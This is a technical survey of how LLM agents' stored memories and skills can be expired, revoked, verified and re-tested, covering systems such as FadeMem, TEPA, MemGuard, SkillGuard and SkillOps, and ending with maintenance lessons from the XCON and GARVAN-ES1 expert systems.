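A search matches entries to the agent's task and is equally likely to return an entry whether it is true or false, so frequent retrieval is not evidence that an entry is true. An expiry timer that restarts whenever an entry is retrieved therefore favors frequently used entries over accurate ones, as Copilot's use-based limit does.

Success in the task is not enough reason to restart an entry's expiry period either, as the note about parallel tests showed. The period should restart only after a check that could have shown the entry to be wrong.

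*FadeMem* (Wei, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which retrieval strongly influences which memories survive. Memories decay along a Weibull curve, with an exponent of 0.8 in the long-term layer and 1.2 in the short-term layer. For a memory with an importance score of zero, the half-lives are 11.25 and 5.02 days respectively. Decay is timed from the memory's creation, but each access strengthens the memory, with smaller gains for repeated access. Frequent access also raises the importance score, which slows decay and can move the memory into the long-term layer. In a simulated month of use, 23% of low-importance memories moved there because of how the agent accessed them.

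At the end of that month, FadeMem retained 82.1% of critical facts, such as user preferences, using 55% of the storage. Mem0, another memory system, retained 78.4% with no reduction in storage. In separate tests, the researchers removed the two-layer structure, the merging of related memories, and the handling of conflicts. Each removal lowered performance on questions that combine several facts. They report no test that removed only decay, so decay's share of the benefit is unknown.

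### Setting decay by type of fact

Bhandari, Wadhwani and colleagues (2026), in *Caching for the Future*, took their idea from western scrub jays, which recover stored worms while they are fresh but turn to stored peanuts after a long delay. Their system, ScrubJay-MEM, asks a language model to classify each new memory as factual, procedural, task-specific or ephemeral. The model also estimates its perishability π, between 0 and 1, and a time horizon τ. The memory's usefulness after time *t* is

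*U* = *V* exp(−π*t*/τ),

where *V* is its starting value. A person's current location might have a π of 0.9 and a horizon of one session, so it loses half its value in less than a session. An occupation with a π of 0.05 and a horizon of 140 sessions takes about 1,900 sessions to lose half. This value is one part of the search score, along with similarity of content, similarity of context and links to other memories.

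The results depended on the model and the task. The scores in the table measure how closely the answers matched the correct ones. EventQA questions are about events in long narratives, and fact consolidation questions are about the latest version of facts that have changed.

| Test | ScrubJay-MEM | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| EventQA, 8-billion-parameter model | 61.6 | 58.9 |
| EventQA, 30-billion-parameter model | 72.8 | 78.7 |
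| Fact consolidation, one fact per question | 7.6 | 22.4 |
| Fact consolidation, several facts per question | 0.4 | 5.4 |

Plain search did better with the larger model, perhaps because it could work out the order of events from the retrieved text. Bhandari and colleagues attribute the poor results on fact consolidation to decay, which hides older statements that the task needs. But Mem0, which doesn't set decay by type of fact, scored even lower on both versions, so decay may not fully explain the poor results.

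On the researchers' own benchmark of 1,320 questions, removing decay lowered the share of fully correct answers from 37.1% to 35.8%. The paper emphasizes a different measure, meant to reward accuracy on memories of an age the system was not calibrated on. That measure is hard to interpret because the printed formula gives a higher score when that accuracy is lower.

A simpler use for age is to include it in the prompt. In another comparison on the same benchmark, a language model answering from retrieved memories was fully correct 62.7% of the time. Adding each memory's age, with advice on which types of fact go out of date quickly, raised this to 67.2%.

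### Replacing a fact after contradictory evidence

Decay lowers the weight of a memory without any sign that it has become false. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, describe a system that waits for such a sign. Each record has a key, which identifies what it is about, and a value, such as the tool that works for a type of file. New evidence with the same key and value supports the record, and evidence with a different value counts against it. From *s* supporting and *f* contrary observations, TEPA estimates the chance that the record is still valid as

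(*s* + 1)/(*s* + *f* + 2).

TEPA revokes a record when this estimate falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. With that rule alone, a record with ten supporting observations would need 25 contrary ones before it was revoked, so a fact that had just become false could stay in use for a long time. TEPA also revokes a record when its recent success rate falls below 0.34, based on at least three outcomes. If the count covers just the last three, two failures are enough. Revoked records stay in an archive for later inspection, and new evidence can restore an old value.

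In the main experiment, the tool that worked for a task changed without any announcement. After the full reversal, the success rates over 50 simulated histories were:

| Memory | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Keeps every record in use (append-only) | 0.210 |
| Overwrites a record after a new success | 0.210 |
| None | 0.309 |
| Clears everything after failures | 0.796 |
| TEPA | 0.950 |

Append-only memory did worse than no memory, as it had in Ren and Zhang's simulated apps. Preferring recent records did no better than keeping them all. Overwriting failed because only a new success could replace an old record, so the agent kept using the old one until it happened on a tool that worked. TEPA could learn from failures as well as successes. Without revocation, its success rate was 0.211. The results were almost the same in a version of the test that ran real tools on real files.

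These tests used deterministic programs instead of language models, and the researchers supplied the rules for extracting keys. When 20% of the keys were wrong, TEPA's success rate fell to 0.777. Free-form lessons would probably be harder to match, because "run the tests one at a time" and "start the database first" are about the same failure but share no obvious key.

In a test with changing user preferences, a version of TEPA that tried out new records before using them scored 0.910 overall, about the same as no memory. Revocation prevented harm in this test but did not make memory useful. On questions about single facts, with a language model writing the answers, TEPA and simple overwriting both scored 0.890, while append-only memory scored 0.583. Overwriting may be enough when new values arrive directly.

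### When the judge of validity is wrong

Replacement and expiry both depend on judging which facts are still valid. *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (Vinayaka, 2026) measured the effect of wrong judgments. The main test compared deleting facts labeled outdated with keeping everything, using 530 synthetic questions with about ten stored facts each. With perfect labels, deletion raised accuracy by 17.5 points for GPT-4o-mini, 20.2 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 23.4 for a larger Claude Sonnet model.

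Vinayaka then corrupted the labels at random on 204 of the questions. The benefit shrank as the labels got worse and disappeared once only about 67% to 76% were correct, depending on the model. At the highest error rate, deletion lowered accuracy by about 18 points in all three models.

Wrongly marking current facts as outdated did more harm than wrongly marking outdated facts as current. In a separate test with Claude Haiku 4.5, deletion still gained 10.7 points when 40% of the relevant labels wrongly marked outdated facts as current. When the same share wrongly marked current facts as outdated, deletion lost 3.3 points. An agent that sees both an old and a new address may still choose the right one, but it can't do so if the new address has been deleted.

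Overall label accuracy therefore does not reliably show whether deletion is safe. A rule-based judge labeled 81% of facts correctly, above every break-even point, but deleting facts based on its labels gained only 0 to 2.6 points. Keeping every fact and adding the labels was also unsafe. With 61% of labels correct, this lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 11.8 points because the model followed wrong labels.

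A designer can instead test deletion on a sample of questions with known answers. Vinayaka used half of the 204 synthetic questions to decide, at each error rate, whether to delete memories or keep them all. On the other half, this policy scored 65.5%, compared with 64.1% for always deleting and 56.9% for always keeping. The evidence is weaker for other questions. On 100 new ones from a published benchmark, deletion raised the score by three points, with a 95% interval from a loss of one point to a gain of eight.

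### MemGuard: keeping the verdict with the record

MemGuard, by Wang and colleagues, is the fullest design of this type. It stores the result of its initial check with each memory and uses that result for as long as the memory exists. After a task, a language model scores the run from 1 to 5 on whether it completed the task, whether the evidence supports the result, whether the actions were valid and whether the lesson would apply elsewhere. MemGuard converts these scores into four fields:

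- The reward is the average score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.
- The confidence reflects how stable and consistent the verdict is.
- The label is "verified success", "verified failure" or "uncertain".
- The time is when the check took place.

If the reward is near the middle of the range or the scores disagree, the model may judge the log again, looking at supporting evidence and possible risks. In one example, a web agent filters a table and edits the first row without checking that it is the right one. The run scores 3, 3, 3 and 2, for a reward of about 0.44. A memory needs a reward of at least 0.70 and a confidence of at least 0.60 to become active, so MemGuard stores a provisional warning to check a row's identity before editing it, rather than storing the run as advice.

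When the agent starts a new task, MemGuard first filters out archived and unsafe records, then ranks the rest by

0.40 × relevance + 0.25 × quality + 0.10 × applicability + 0.10 × recency + 0.15 × successful reuse − 0.20 × conflict − 0.15 × staleness − 0.30 × verifier risk,

with every term between 0 and 1. There is no decay formula. Recency and staleness together can change the score by at most 0.25, less than relevance alone. The term for successful reuse also has the weakness of retrieval counts, since a task can succeed despite a wrong memory.

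Two records conflict if they cover similar situations but recommend different actions or have different labels. MemGuard settles the conflict by comparing their labels, reward, confidence, recency and use, in that order. It also merges duplicates and archives outdated, weak or replaced records. The active store holds at most 384 records for terminal and software tasks and 512 for web tasks.

### What MemGuard gained, and what it missed

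The researchers compared MemGuard with a filter that used the same kind of check to decide which memories to admit but made no further use of the verdict. MemGuard did better in all 16 combinations of four models and four benchmarks, by 1.1 to 6.4 points. The table gives the results for Qwen-3.5-Plus, including a test in which MemGuard's check had no access to the run's status, such as whether public tests had passed.

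| Benchmark | No memory | One-time filter | MemGuard | MemGuard, run status hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 60.8% | 64.8% | 67.4% | 66.6% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 76.6% | 81.9% | 83.6% | 82.4% |
| WebArena (website tasks) | 44.2% | 52.0% | 58.4% | 56.5% |
| Mind2Web (steps on websites) | 42.3% | 50.0% | 51.8% | 50.3% |

Hiding the status lowered performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points. The check still received the log of the run, which can contain tool outputs and error messages, so this result doesn't show that it can work without external feedback.

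The comparison with the filter tests ranking, merging, conflicts, warnings and archiving together. No reported test removes only the terms for age, so the results give little evidence about the effect of expiry alone. A simpler version that kept only the label and confidence scored 0.7 to 1.5 points lower than the full design, so those two fields are a reasonable place to start.

The researchers reviewed 800 of the check's verdicts to measure its errors. They agreed with 86% of those from Qwen-3.5-Plus and 83% of those from the weaker Qwen-3.5-Flash. The errors included 60 false accepts, and MemGuard's later steps kept 38 of these from becoming active advice. The agent later retrieved 18 of the other 22, and 12 influenced an action. Six were associated with a failed task. The researchers also compared about 52,000 verdicts with the benchmarks' own results and found that the check passed 9.3%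 of failed runs.

MemGuard can keep a doubtful memory as provisional instead of deleting it. This makes a mistaken rejection easier to reverse, which matters because wrongly deleted facts did a lot of harm in Vinayaka's experiments.

MemGuard's checks and upkeep used 4,000 to 5,800 tokens per task, depending on the model. Agents with MemGuard took fewer steps, which offset part of this. Overall, they used 1,000 to 2,500 more tokens and 5 to 15 more seconds per task than agents without memory. With Qwen-3.5-Plus, agents used about 81,000 tokens per task with MemGuard, 78,500 without memory and 84,000 with ReasoningBank. MemGuard needs far less compute than FGSE, which runs the agent 80 times per candidate lesson, but it relies on a model's reading of the log instead of new trials.

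MemGuard's advantage over ReasoningBank grew as the memory store filled. The two were tested on 2,294 software issues in chronological order. They solved the same share of the first fifth, but MemGuard solved 5.9 percentage points more of the last fifth.

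## Re-testing and retiring skills when the environment changes

MemGuard judges a memory only when the agent stores it. If a skill is stored as code, software can also rerun its tests whenever the environment changes. This is useful because a script that passed every test in March can fail in June even if nobody has edited it.

### What breaks a stored skill

The table shows six kinds of change that could break the script that rebuilds the test database and fills it with sample customers.

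| What changes | How it could break the script |
|---|---|
| An interface | The database's command-line tool renames its reset option, and the script stops with an error |
| A library version | A new date library reads 03/04 as 3 April instead of 4 March, and the script stores wrong dates |
| A data format | The customer table now needs separate first and last names |
| A policy | The company bans real email domains in test data, so the script still runs but breaks a rule |
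| A companion skill | An agent edits the skill that starts the database, which no longer waits for the server |
| The underlying model | A new model can rebuild the database unaided, and the script's fixed steps get in its way |

*Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) divides changes outside the library into eight types: moved web addresses, new version numbers, changed settings, migrated interfaces, deprecated functions, new data schemas, new authentication methods and updated dependencies. The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) adds that base models, runtimes and safety constraints also change after someone writes a skill. In *SkillForge* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model kept training while it used a skill library. Some skills that had once helped began to interfere, mostly because their procedures were too rigid.

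An agent can also damage a skill by trying to improve it. *SKILL-KD* (2026) describes a rule for extracting numbers from documents that kept changing as new cases arrived. One edit made the rule keep units, another made it drop units already stated in the question, and a later one changed it again for currencies.

Many of these changes cause no error message. Duan, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Repo2Skill-Evo*, examined skills written for one version of a software project after the next version came out. Across 105 releases from 57 projects, the median release made 92 lines of the stored skills wrong. An agent could still find and follow those lines. The researchers chose releases that were likely to affect skills, so the figures don't show how often an ordinary release affects them.

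### From a change to a decision

Before the environment changes, the designer stores each skill's tests, the last version of the skill that passed them, and the versions of the tools, libraries, data formats and model used in that test run.

Software can then compare this record with the current environment. Checking every address and version number in a skill's text produces too many alerts, because many of these values appear only in comments or examples. In tests by Fan and colleagues, this approach raised false alarms in 40% of cases where nothing relevant had changed. Their system, SkillGuard, first uses a model to identify which values the skill relies on, and it raised no false alarms in 599 such cases.

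Detection can't replace regular tests, because SkillGuard still misses many changes. When given the old and new values, it caught 76% of harmful changes with the best of five models and 24% with the worst. In a test on 49 real skills, where it wasn't told what had changed, it found 12 of the 22 skills known to be out of date. It also flagged two more that later proved to be out of date.

After an alert, the first skills to test are those whose records name the changed item, then skills that call them or share their files. A new model can affect every skill, so a designer has to start with the ones the agent uses most or whose mistakes do the most harm.

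The tests should run several times, because agents also fail by chance. *EvoMoSkill* (2026) compares a skill's current success rate on fixed tasks with its rate at admission, over the same number of runs, and retires the skill only after a sustained decline. If the old environment is still available, running the tests there too shows whether the change caused the failure.

The result points to one of four actions:

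- Repair the skill if the agent still needs it and the tests show what no longer holds.
- Restrict it if it still works in some places, such as projects that use the old library.
- Roll it back if an edit to the skill caused the failure. An older version won't help if the outside interface has changed.
- Retire it if the agent no longer needs it. *EvoMoSkill* keeps retired skills as inactive drafts that it can revise and test again.

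In Fan and colleagues' tests, a model repaired outdated skills in 78% of cases when SkillGuard identified the failed assumption, compared with 10% when it was told only that the skill was out of date. With a plain description of the change, it succeeded in 60% of cases, and the difference from 78% could be due to chance. All three attempts to repair skills after a change in authentication method failed. The researchers counted a repair as successful if the new value had replaced the old one in the skill's text, so a repaired skill still has to pass its tests.

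Updating skills after a whole software release is harder. Duan and colleagues gave six models the old skills and each release's code changes, and measured the accuracy of their edits with an F1 score. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 69.7%, though newer models may do better. GPT-5.4 changed almost three times as many lines as were out of date, while MiniMax-M2.5 changed only 23% of the outdated lines. On the 20 hardest releases, telling the models which files to look at raised the average score from 32.8% to 45.0%.

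### Tests that stay with the skill

Yi, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Regression-Test*, give each skill a lasting set of tests, which they call a behavioral contract. Every later edit has to pass it. The system keeps up to 64 logs of tasks in which the agent retrieved the skill, including failures, and a second model turns them into eight tests. Each test has a reworded input from a past task, a condition for the new run to meet, and a label that marks a failure as critical or as a warning. The conditions are of three kinds:

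- An outcome condition requires the right answer, allowing for harmless differences in wording or order.
- A trace condition requires a particular step, such as removing duplicates before ranking search results.
- A negative condition rules out a mistake from an earlier failed run.

Ordinary code checks these conditions where it can, and a majority of five model votes decides the rest.

The paper illustrates the trace condition with a skill that removes duplicate search results and then ranks the rest. An agent installs a better ranking method but accidentally drops the first step. When the results contain no duplicates, the answers stay the same and the outcome tests pass. A trace test on results with many duplicates exposes the missing step, and the agent restores it while keeping the new ranking method.

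If an edit passes all eight tests, the system accepts it. If more than half of the tests end in critical failures, the system keeps the old version. Otherwise, the agent gets up to three attempts to repair the edit, always against the same tests. A merged skill has to pass the tests of both originals. Before deleting a skill, the system checks that the rest of the library can pass the deleted skill's tests. A new skill enters without such tests because it has no history, so it still needs the acceptance tests described earlier.

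Yi and colleagues added the contracts to four skill-editing methods and tested each on three benchmarks. In all 12 combinations, accuracy on old tasks was 8.3 to 11.4 points higher than without contracts, while accuracy on new tasks was 0.8 to 1.5 points lower. The table compares alternatives for one combination, and all the checks in it allowed repairs.

| Check on each edit | Accuracy lost on old tasks | Accuracy on new tasks | Added running time |
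|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.7 points | 62.4% | none |
| One review by a model | 9.6 points | 60.6% | 14.0% |
| New tests for every edit, same budget | 8.9 points | 60.4% | 14.0% |
| New tests for every edit, no budget limit | 7.1 points | 60.8% | 23.1% |
| Lasting contract | 7.3 points | 60.9% | 14.0% |

With no limit on resources, writing new tests for every edit protected old tasks about as well as keeping the same tests, so keeping tests mainly saves work. Fixed tests are also harder to pass by accident during repairs. Of the versions accepted after a repair, 9% damaged performance on old tasks when the tests stayed the same, compared with 24% when a model wrote new tests after seeing the edit.

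Requiring a skill to match its saved past outputs exactly worked less well than using contracts. Skills checked by exact match passed 97.2% of tests on the saved inputs but only 71.0% on reworded versions, while skills checked with contracts passed 96.1% and 90.3%.

In a test on 600 edits, half of them harmful, the contracts missed 11% of the harmful edits and rejected 8% of the others. A single model review missed 21% and rejected 16%. The hardest harmful edits to catch were those that narrowed a skill to the latest task. In a separate test, the contracts missed 34% of edits whose side effects carried over between calls and 47% of those that caused an irreversible external action.

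They did less well on real changes. The team replayed 204 changes that developers had already merged into a public skill repository, 23 of which later needed a fix because they had broken old behavior. The system would have rejected seven of the 23, accepted four after repairs, and accepted the other 12 unchanged.

Contracts can also turn an old mistake into a requirement. When the researchers recorded faulty outputs of 60 skills as correct, the resulting tests blocked 31% of the correct fixes. Dropping a test when it contradicted a known correct answer reduced that share to 8%, but a deployed agent often has no such answer.

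The checks added 11% to 16% to running time across the 12 combinations, and almost half of the extra time in the default setup was spent running the tests. The extra time hardly grew with the size of the library and was 15.6% with 400 skills, as long as the system wrote new tests only for skills with new logs. The tests also helped 18 software-engineering students judge edits. They were correct 84.6% of the time when they saw the tests and 54.8% when they saw only the changed text.

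These experiments changed the skills but not the tools or data the skills rely on. A designer could run the same tests after the tools or data change, but should do so before the system writes replacements. The system rewrites its tests every 50 rounds and discards any new test that the current skill fails. If a new data format has broken the skill, the system would discard the new tests that reveal the fault.

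### Maintaining a whole library

*SkillOps* (Song, Pu and Zhao, 2026) describes a maintenance pass over a whole skill library that also looks for faults between skills, such as near-identical scripts. The pass records what each skill needs, does and produces, how to check its output, and how it is known to fail. It then applies five actions.

| Action | When SkillOps uses it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
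| Merge | Two skills have the same content | Keeps the more useful one |
| Repair | A skill often fails, or depends on one that does | Restores missing files from a matching copy |
| Retire | A skill is seldom useful and has a duplicate | Removes it |
| Add a validator | Nothing checks the skill's product | Copies a check from a matching skill |
| Add an adapter | One skill's output doesn't fit the next skill's input | Inserts a conversion step |

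To create damaged libraries, the researchers altered real skills in six ways. They made renamed duplicates and copies that referred to outdated library versions. They also removed checks, removed files, declared the wrong output type, and added tags that made a skill too narrow, such as "q3-2025-only".

With a library of 200 skills, SkillOps planned 79.5% of household tasks in ALFWorld correctly, compared with 70.6% for the best competing method, in which a model ranked the skills and wrote the plan. Seven other agents gained between 0 and 2.9 points when given the maintained library with no other changes. One maintenance pass over 2,000 skills took nine model calls and cost about a quarter of a cent.

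The headline result provides little evidence about repairing damage, because the 200-skill library contained none of the injected faults. In a further test, the rival system also scored 79.5% when given the same structured details of each task. Turning off maintenance lowered SkillOps's success rate by 7.6 points both with 200 undamaged skills and with 1,000 skills, many of them damaged. If the gain from maintenance came mainly from repairs, it should have been larger in the damaged library.

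Injected damage is useful for checking a repair method because researchers know exactly what is wrong. It can't show how often skills break in use, which faults are common or whether anyone would notice them. SkillOps can also restore a damaged skill from an intact copy in the same library. That wouldn't work when a real release changes an interface, because every copy goes out of date at once. The releases that Duan and colleagues collected are a better test of repair, although they don't show how often skills break in use either.

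### When a skill makes no difference

One way to decide whether to keep a skill is to run the agent with and without it and retire the skill if the results are the same. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Gain*, point out that a difference of zero can mean two things. Suppose the database script originally raised the agent's success rate from 20% to 90%.

| Situation | With the script | Without it | Difference | Action |
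|---|---|---|---|---|
| The script works | 90% | 20% | 70 points | Keep |
| A new model no longer needs it | 90% | 90% | 0 | Retire for that model |
| A new data format has broken it | 20% | 20% | 0 | Repair |

The researchers call a skill internalized when the model can do the task without it, and uncovered when the model fails both with and without it. The skill makes no real difference in either case, so repeating the comparison can't distinguish them. The model's score without the skill distinguishes them because it is higher when the skill is internalized.

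In one method, a model writes a task that states a skill's goal but not the knowledge the skill supplies. The agent attempts the task three times without the skill, and its score is the share of the relevant requirements it meets. A score of at least 0.8 is a reason to retire the skill. However, the task may be too easy, so retirement also requires at least one other model to score more than 0.1 higher with the skill than without it. Nearly half of the tasks with high scores failed this check. If the agent scores below 0.4 without the skill, it also tries the task with the skill, and the skill is marked for repair if that score is below 0.4 too. Retirement is reversible and applies only to the model tested.

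The team compared this rule with one that retires a skill when the two scores differ by less than 0.1. Among 844 skills, the difference rule retired 57.5% of the uncovered ones. The new rule retired none, but only because the definition of "uncovered" requires a low score without the skill. In a fairer comparison, the researchers used one task to decide whether to retire a skill and another to classify it. The difference rule then retired 45% of uncovered skills and the new rule 14%, based on only 29 cases.

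Neither rule had an effect on later work that could be distinguished from noise. Across 81 tasks from the SkillsBench benchmark, deleting the 18 skills chosen by the new rule raised the average reward by 0.2 points, and deleting the 31 chosen by a pass-or-fail version of the difference rule lowered it by 0.6 points.

A simpler fix is to keep the difference rule but also require a score of at least 0.7 with the skill. This version removed no uncovered skills among the 844. Its decisions were about as consistent from task to task as the new rule's. It also kept skills that still improved an already good score, 39 of which the new rule retired. It is the better choice when accuracy matters more than a small library.

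All of these rules require new runs when the model changes. Any two of the four models tested led to different decisions on 14% to 23% of skills. Reusing the existing tasks makes the new measurement 61% cheaper. Varied tasks are also more informative than repeated runs. Running three tasks once each would misclassify an estimated 11.4% of skills, compared with 16.1% for running one task three times.

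*Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise treats removing harmful skills and retiring mastered ones as separate decisions. Both were rare in its training run, where most skills that left the library did so because it was full.

### How often to test

Frequent tests cost money, while infrequent ones leave broken skills in use for longer. Suppose a test costs *c*, a skill breaks at a rate of *h* per week, the agent uses it *u* times a week, and each use of a broken skill costs *d*. If tests are *T* weeks apart, they cost *c*/*T* per week. A break happens on average halfway between two tests, so the agent uses the broken skill for *T*/2 weeks. The total weekly cost is about

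*c*/*T* + *hudT*/2.

The first term falls as *T* grows and the second rises. The total is lowest where the slope is zero, which means *c*/*T*² = *hud*/2, so the best interval is

*T* = √(2*c*/(*hud*)).

With a test that costs $0.50, a break rate of 0.02 per week, ten uses a week and a cost of $2 per bad use, *T* is √2.5 weeks, or about 11 days. The total cost is $0.63 a week, split equally between tests and bad uses. Rough estimates are good enough, because testing twice or half as often as the ideal raises the total by only 25%.

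The formula assumes that skills break at a steady rate and that breaks are rare compared with tests. It also assumes that every test catches any existing break and raises no false alarms, that the agent stops using a broken skill at once, and that nobody notices the fault sooner. If each test has only a 50% chance of catching a break, the best interval in the example falls to about six days. Testing more often doesn't help with a fault that the test can never detect.

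Testing a rarely used skill just before each use is cheaper than testing it on a schedule. It costs *uc* per week, which is less than scheduled testing costs when *u* is below 2*hd*/*c*, or about one use every six weeks in the example. Testing before each use also makes sense for a skill that takes irreversible actions, because the average cost per mistake can hide a disastrous one.

Testing after a detected change works best when changes are visible and alerts are few. If software detects every harmful change immediately and raises *r* alerts a week for a skill, including false ones, the tests cost *rc* a week. This is less than the cost of the schedule when *r* is below √(2*hud*/*c*), or about 1.3 alerts a week in the example. The skill breaks about once a year, so testing after alerts costs less even with 60 alerts for each real break.

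A detector that misses some breaks needs to be combined with scheduled tests. If it misses 45% of breaks, as SkillGuard did in its live trial, the scheduled tests only have to catch those missed breaks, and the best interval between tests grows from 11 to about 16 days. The combination then costs less than a schedule alone only if the skill gets fewer than about 0.4 alerts a week. For a website or hosted model that changes without notice, a schedule may be the only option. When changes come on known dates, such as a quarterly release, the best time to test is on the release day, before the agent next uses the skill.

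## What maintaining rule-based expert systems cost

How often to re-test an agent's skills depends on how often they break, but skill libraries are too new to have a long record of this. The closest record comes from expert systems, programs that companies and hospitals began using in the 1980s to apply specialists' knowledge. They store it as if-then rules, usually written by people. Like an agent's lessons, the rules were added a few at a time, often after a mistake, and someone had to keep them correct for years.

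### Why a new rule can upset old ones

XCON, which began as a research program called R1, is one of the best-documented expert systems. Customers of Digital Equipment Corporation could choose their own mix of computer parts. XCON added whatever was missing from an order and worked out where each of about 90 components should go. *The Formative Years* (1981), by XCON's designer, McDermott, explains that an interpreter compares every rule with a working memory, which describes the order and the partly finished layout. The interpreter applies one rule whose conditions hold, then starts again. If two rules fit and one uses all the other's data plus more, the interpreter picks the one that uses more, because it is more specific.

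Each step changes the working memory, which affects which rules match next. Suppose one rule puts disk drives in the next free slot, and another puts the power supply in the bottom slot if that slot is free. A developer then adds a rule that puts large drives in the bottom slot. The new rule may be right about drives, but it can leave the power supply without a slot, even though nobody edited the power supply's rule. Gaines and Compton, in *Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases* (1995), point out that rules look modular, but the effects of changing one aren't confined to that rule.

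### XCON from 250 rules to 6,200

| Date | Rules | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Prototype that could configure simple orders |
| September 1979 | 750 | Special cases added |
| Mid-1980 | 500 | Program rewritten |
| December 1980 | 850 | New features and corrections added |
| About 1984 | 2,500 | In use for all VAX-11 computers made in the United States |
| 1987 | 6,200 | About half the rules changing every year |

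Handling special cases took twice as many rules as the basic task. In late 1979, six experts spent about 58 hours checking XCON's layouts for 50 recent orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. Digital then expected XCON to soon get at least 90% of orders right. Instead, from May to December 1980, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. The reports were split fairly evenly among wrong rules, missing rules, wrong component data, bad input and cases where nothing was wrong.

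By that breakdown, faults in XCON's rules or data affected about 24 of every 100 orders, the same rate as the test's 12 mistakes in 50. Correcting those mistakes had not visibly lowered the rate, because new orders exposed new gaps. Orders had also become more complex, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. McDermott's explanation is that XCON had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders. A lesson that has passed sixteen probes has likewise been tested on only a small fraction of the cases it could apply to.

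Adding rules piecemeal made the rule base "convoluted," according to McDermott, with redundant rules and groups of special rules where one general rule would do. His team spent four months of labor rewriting XCON in a newer version of its programming language. The new version had a third fewer rules and could do slightly more. The team eliminated about 150 rules by finding repetition, generalizations or simpler strategies. By December, the number of rules had passed its old peak, and McDermott expected XCON to need another rewrite.

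Developing XCON's rules up to the 1979 test took less than one person-year. Digital then set up a group of twelve people to look after the program. Five maintained and extended the rules, three collected component data, three worked on how other departments used the program, and one managed the group. Polit, writing from inside Digital in *R1 And Beyond* (1984), says maintenance is probably the largest cost of an expert system. Digital eventually trained its maintainers with a 14-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship.

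*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that XCON had 6,200 rules in its seventh year and that half changed annually, which meant changing about 60 rules a week. Much of this work came from new products, not from rules that had been wrong all along. Wright (1993) cites a Digital estimate that 40–50% of XCON's product knowledge changed each year. If every changed rule had first broken, the break rate would be about 0.01 per rule per week, half the rate in the earlier test-schedule example, and the best interval between tests in that example would be 16 days instead of 11.

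XCON still performed satisfactorily in 1987, but it had become increasingly difficult to change, so Digital began rewriting it in a new rule language called RIME, short for "R1's Implicit Made Explicit". The name refers to a common problem in large rule bases. Yen, Juang and MacGregor note in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability* that a rule's function is usually not well specified, which makes the rule hard to understand and change. Soloway and colleagues assessed RIME's potential while Digital was still writing the new version, so their paper can't show how much the restructuring saved in the long run.

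XCON apparently saved enough to cover its upkeep. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a lecture page, reports savings of $25 million a year and says XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95–98% accuracy. A University of Auckland course text gives Digital's claim as about $40 million a year, against a cost of "many millions". Neither source breaks the figures down, but even sixty maintainers at $100,000 each would have cost $6 million a year, so heavy upkeep doesn't show that XCON was a poor investment.

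### GARVAN-ES1 and the missing context

GARVAN-ES1, a medical system at the Garvan Institute in Sydney, had the same difficulty with far fewer rules. It added comments to thyroid test results to help family doctors interpret them. It went into routine use in 1984 and produced about 6,000 interpretations a year. By the time it had about 650 rules covering 60 diagnoses, it had become hard to maintain.

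In 1990, Compton and Jansen attributed the problem to the way people state what they know. An expert asked about a diagnosis justifies it rather than reporting how they reached it, and the justification depends on what they are comparing the diagnosis with. The justification is accurate in that context but becomes misleading once a developer turns it into a rule that applies everywhere.

Their remedy, ripple-down rules, keeps the context. When the system gets a case wrong, the expert adds an exception to the rule that produced the answer, leaving the rule itself unchanged. The system stores the case, called a cornerstone case, alongside the exception.

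Gaines and Compton illustrate the method with rules from a rebuilt GARVAN-ES1, three of which form a chain. In these rules, T3 is a thyroid hormone, FTI is an index of another, and TSH is the hormone that stimulates the thyroid. Diagnoses appear as code numbers.

| Rule | Condition | Diagnosis | Stored case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low hormones | T3 and FTI are low | 32 | Case 2 |
| High TSH, an exception to "low hormones" | TSH is high | 11 | Case 25 |
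| Sick, an exception to "high TSH" | The patient is recorded as sick | 15 | Case 41 |

When case 41 arrived, the system had only the first two rules. The patient had low T3, low FTI and high TSH, so the system gave diagnosis 11, but the expert decided that the right answer was 15. The expert had to add an exception that covered case 41 without changing the diagnosis for case 25, which had prompted the "high TSH" rule. The two cases differed in three relevant ways: whether the patient was sick, whether she was recorded as ovulatory, and whether the record included a high value for borderline TSH. The expert chose sickness as the condition for the third rule.

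The system still gives case 25 diagnosis 11 because that patient was not sick. The patient in case 2 was also sick, but her TSH was normal, so the system never reaches the new rule and still gives diagnosis 32. A free-standing rule that gave every sick patient diagnosis 15 would have applied to her as well. The expert can give a short reason because the rule's position supplies the other conditions.

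This arrangement also limits which cases need checking. *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009) quotes an early procedure that checked all the cornerstone cases after every change. In the chained version, a new rule can affect only cases that fell under one existing rule, so the expert compares the new case with just those.

### How fast experts could add rules

The rebuilt GARVAN-ES1 had about 550 simpler rules, and people could add rules at ten an hour instead of about two a day, which is forty times as fast assuming an eight-hour day. Some of that speedup probably came from rebuilding a system whose cases and diagnoses were already known, so it overstates what the method would save on a new subject.

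Later use supports the claim that rules stay easy to add. UNSW's *Ripple Down Rules* describes a pathology laboratory whose pathologists built more than 16,000 rules as a minor extension of their normal duties. In *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* (2011), Compton, Peters and colleagues analyzed several years of logs from Pacific Knowledge Systems, which sells the method. They found that experts kept adding rules for years and could add them very quickly whatever the size or age of the rule base. This speed doesn't show that the rules were correct.

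Exceptions have their own drawbacks. In the purest form of the method, nobody deletes or edits a rule, so outdated rules remain underneath their corrections. Richards also shows that the single-answer version needs repeated rules when an expert wants several kinds of conclusion from one case. In a small example about animals, adding the animal's type to its name took ten rules in that version and eight in a version that allows several answers.

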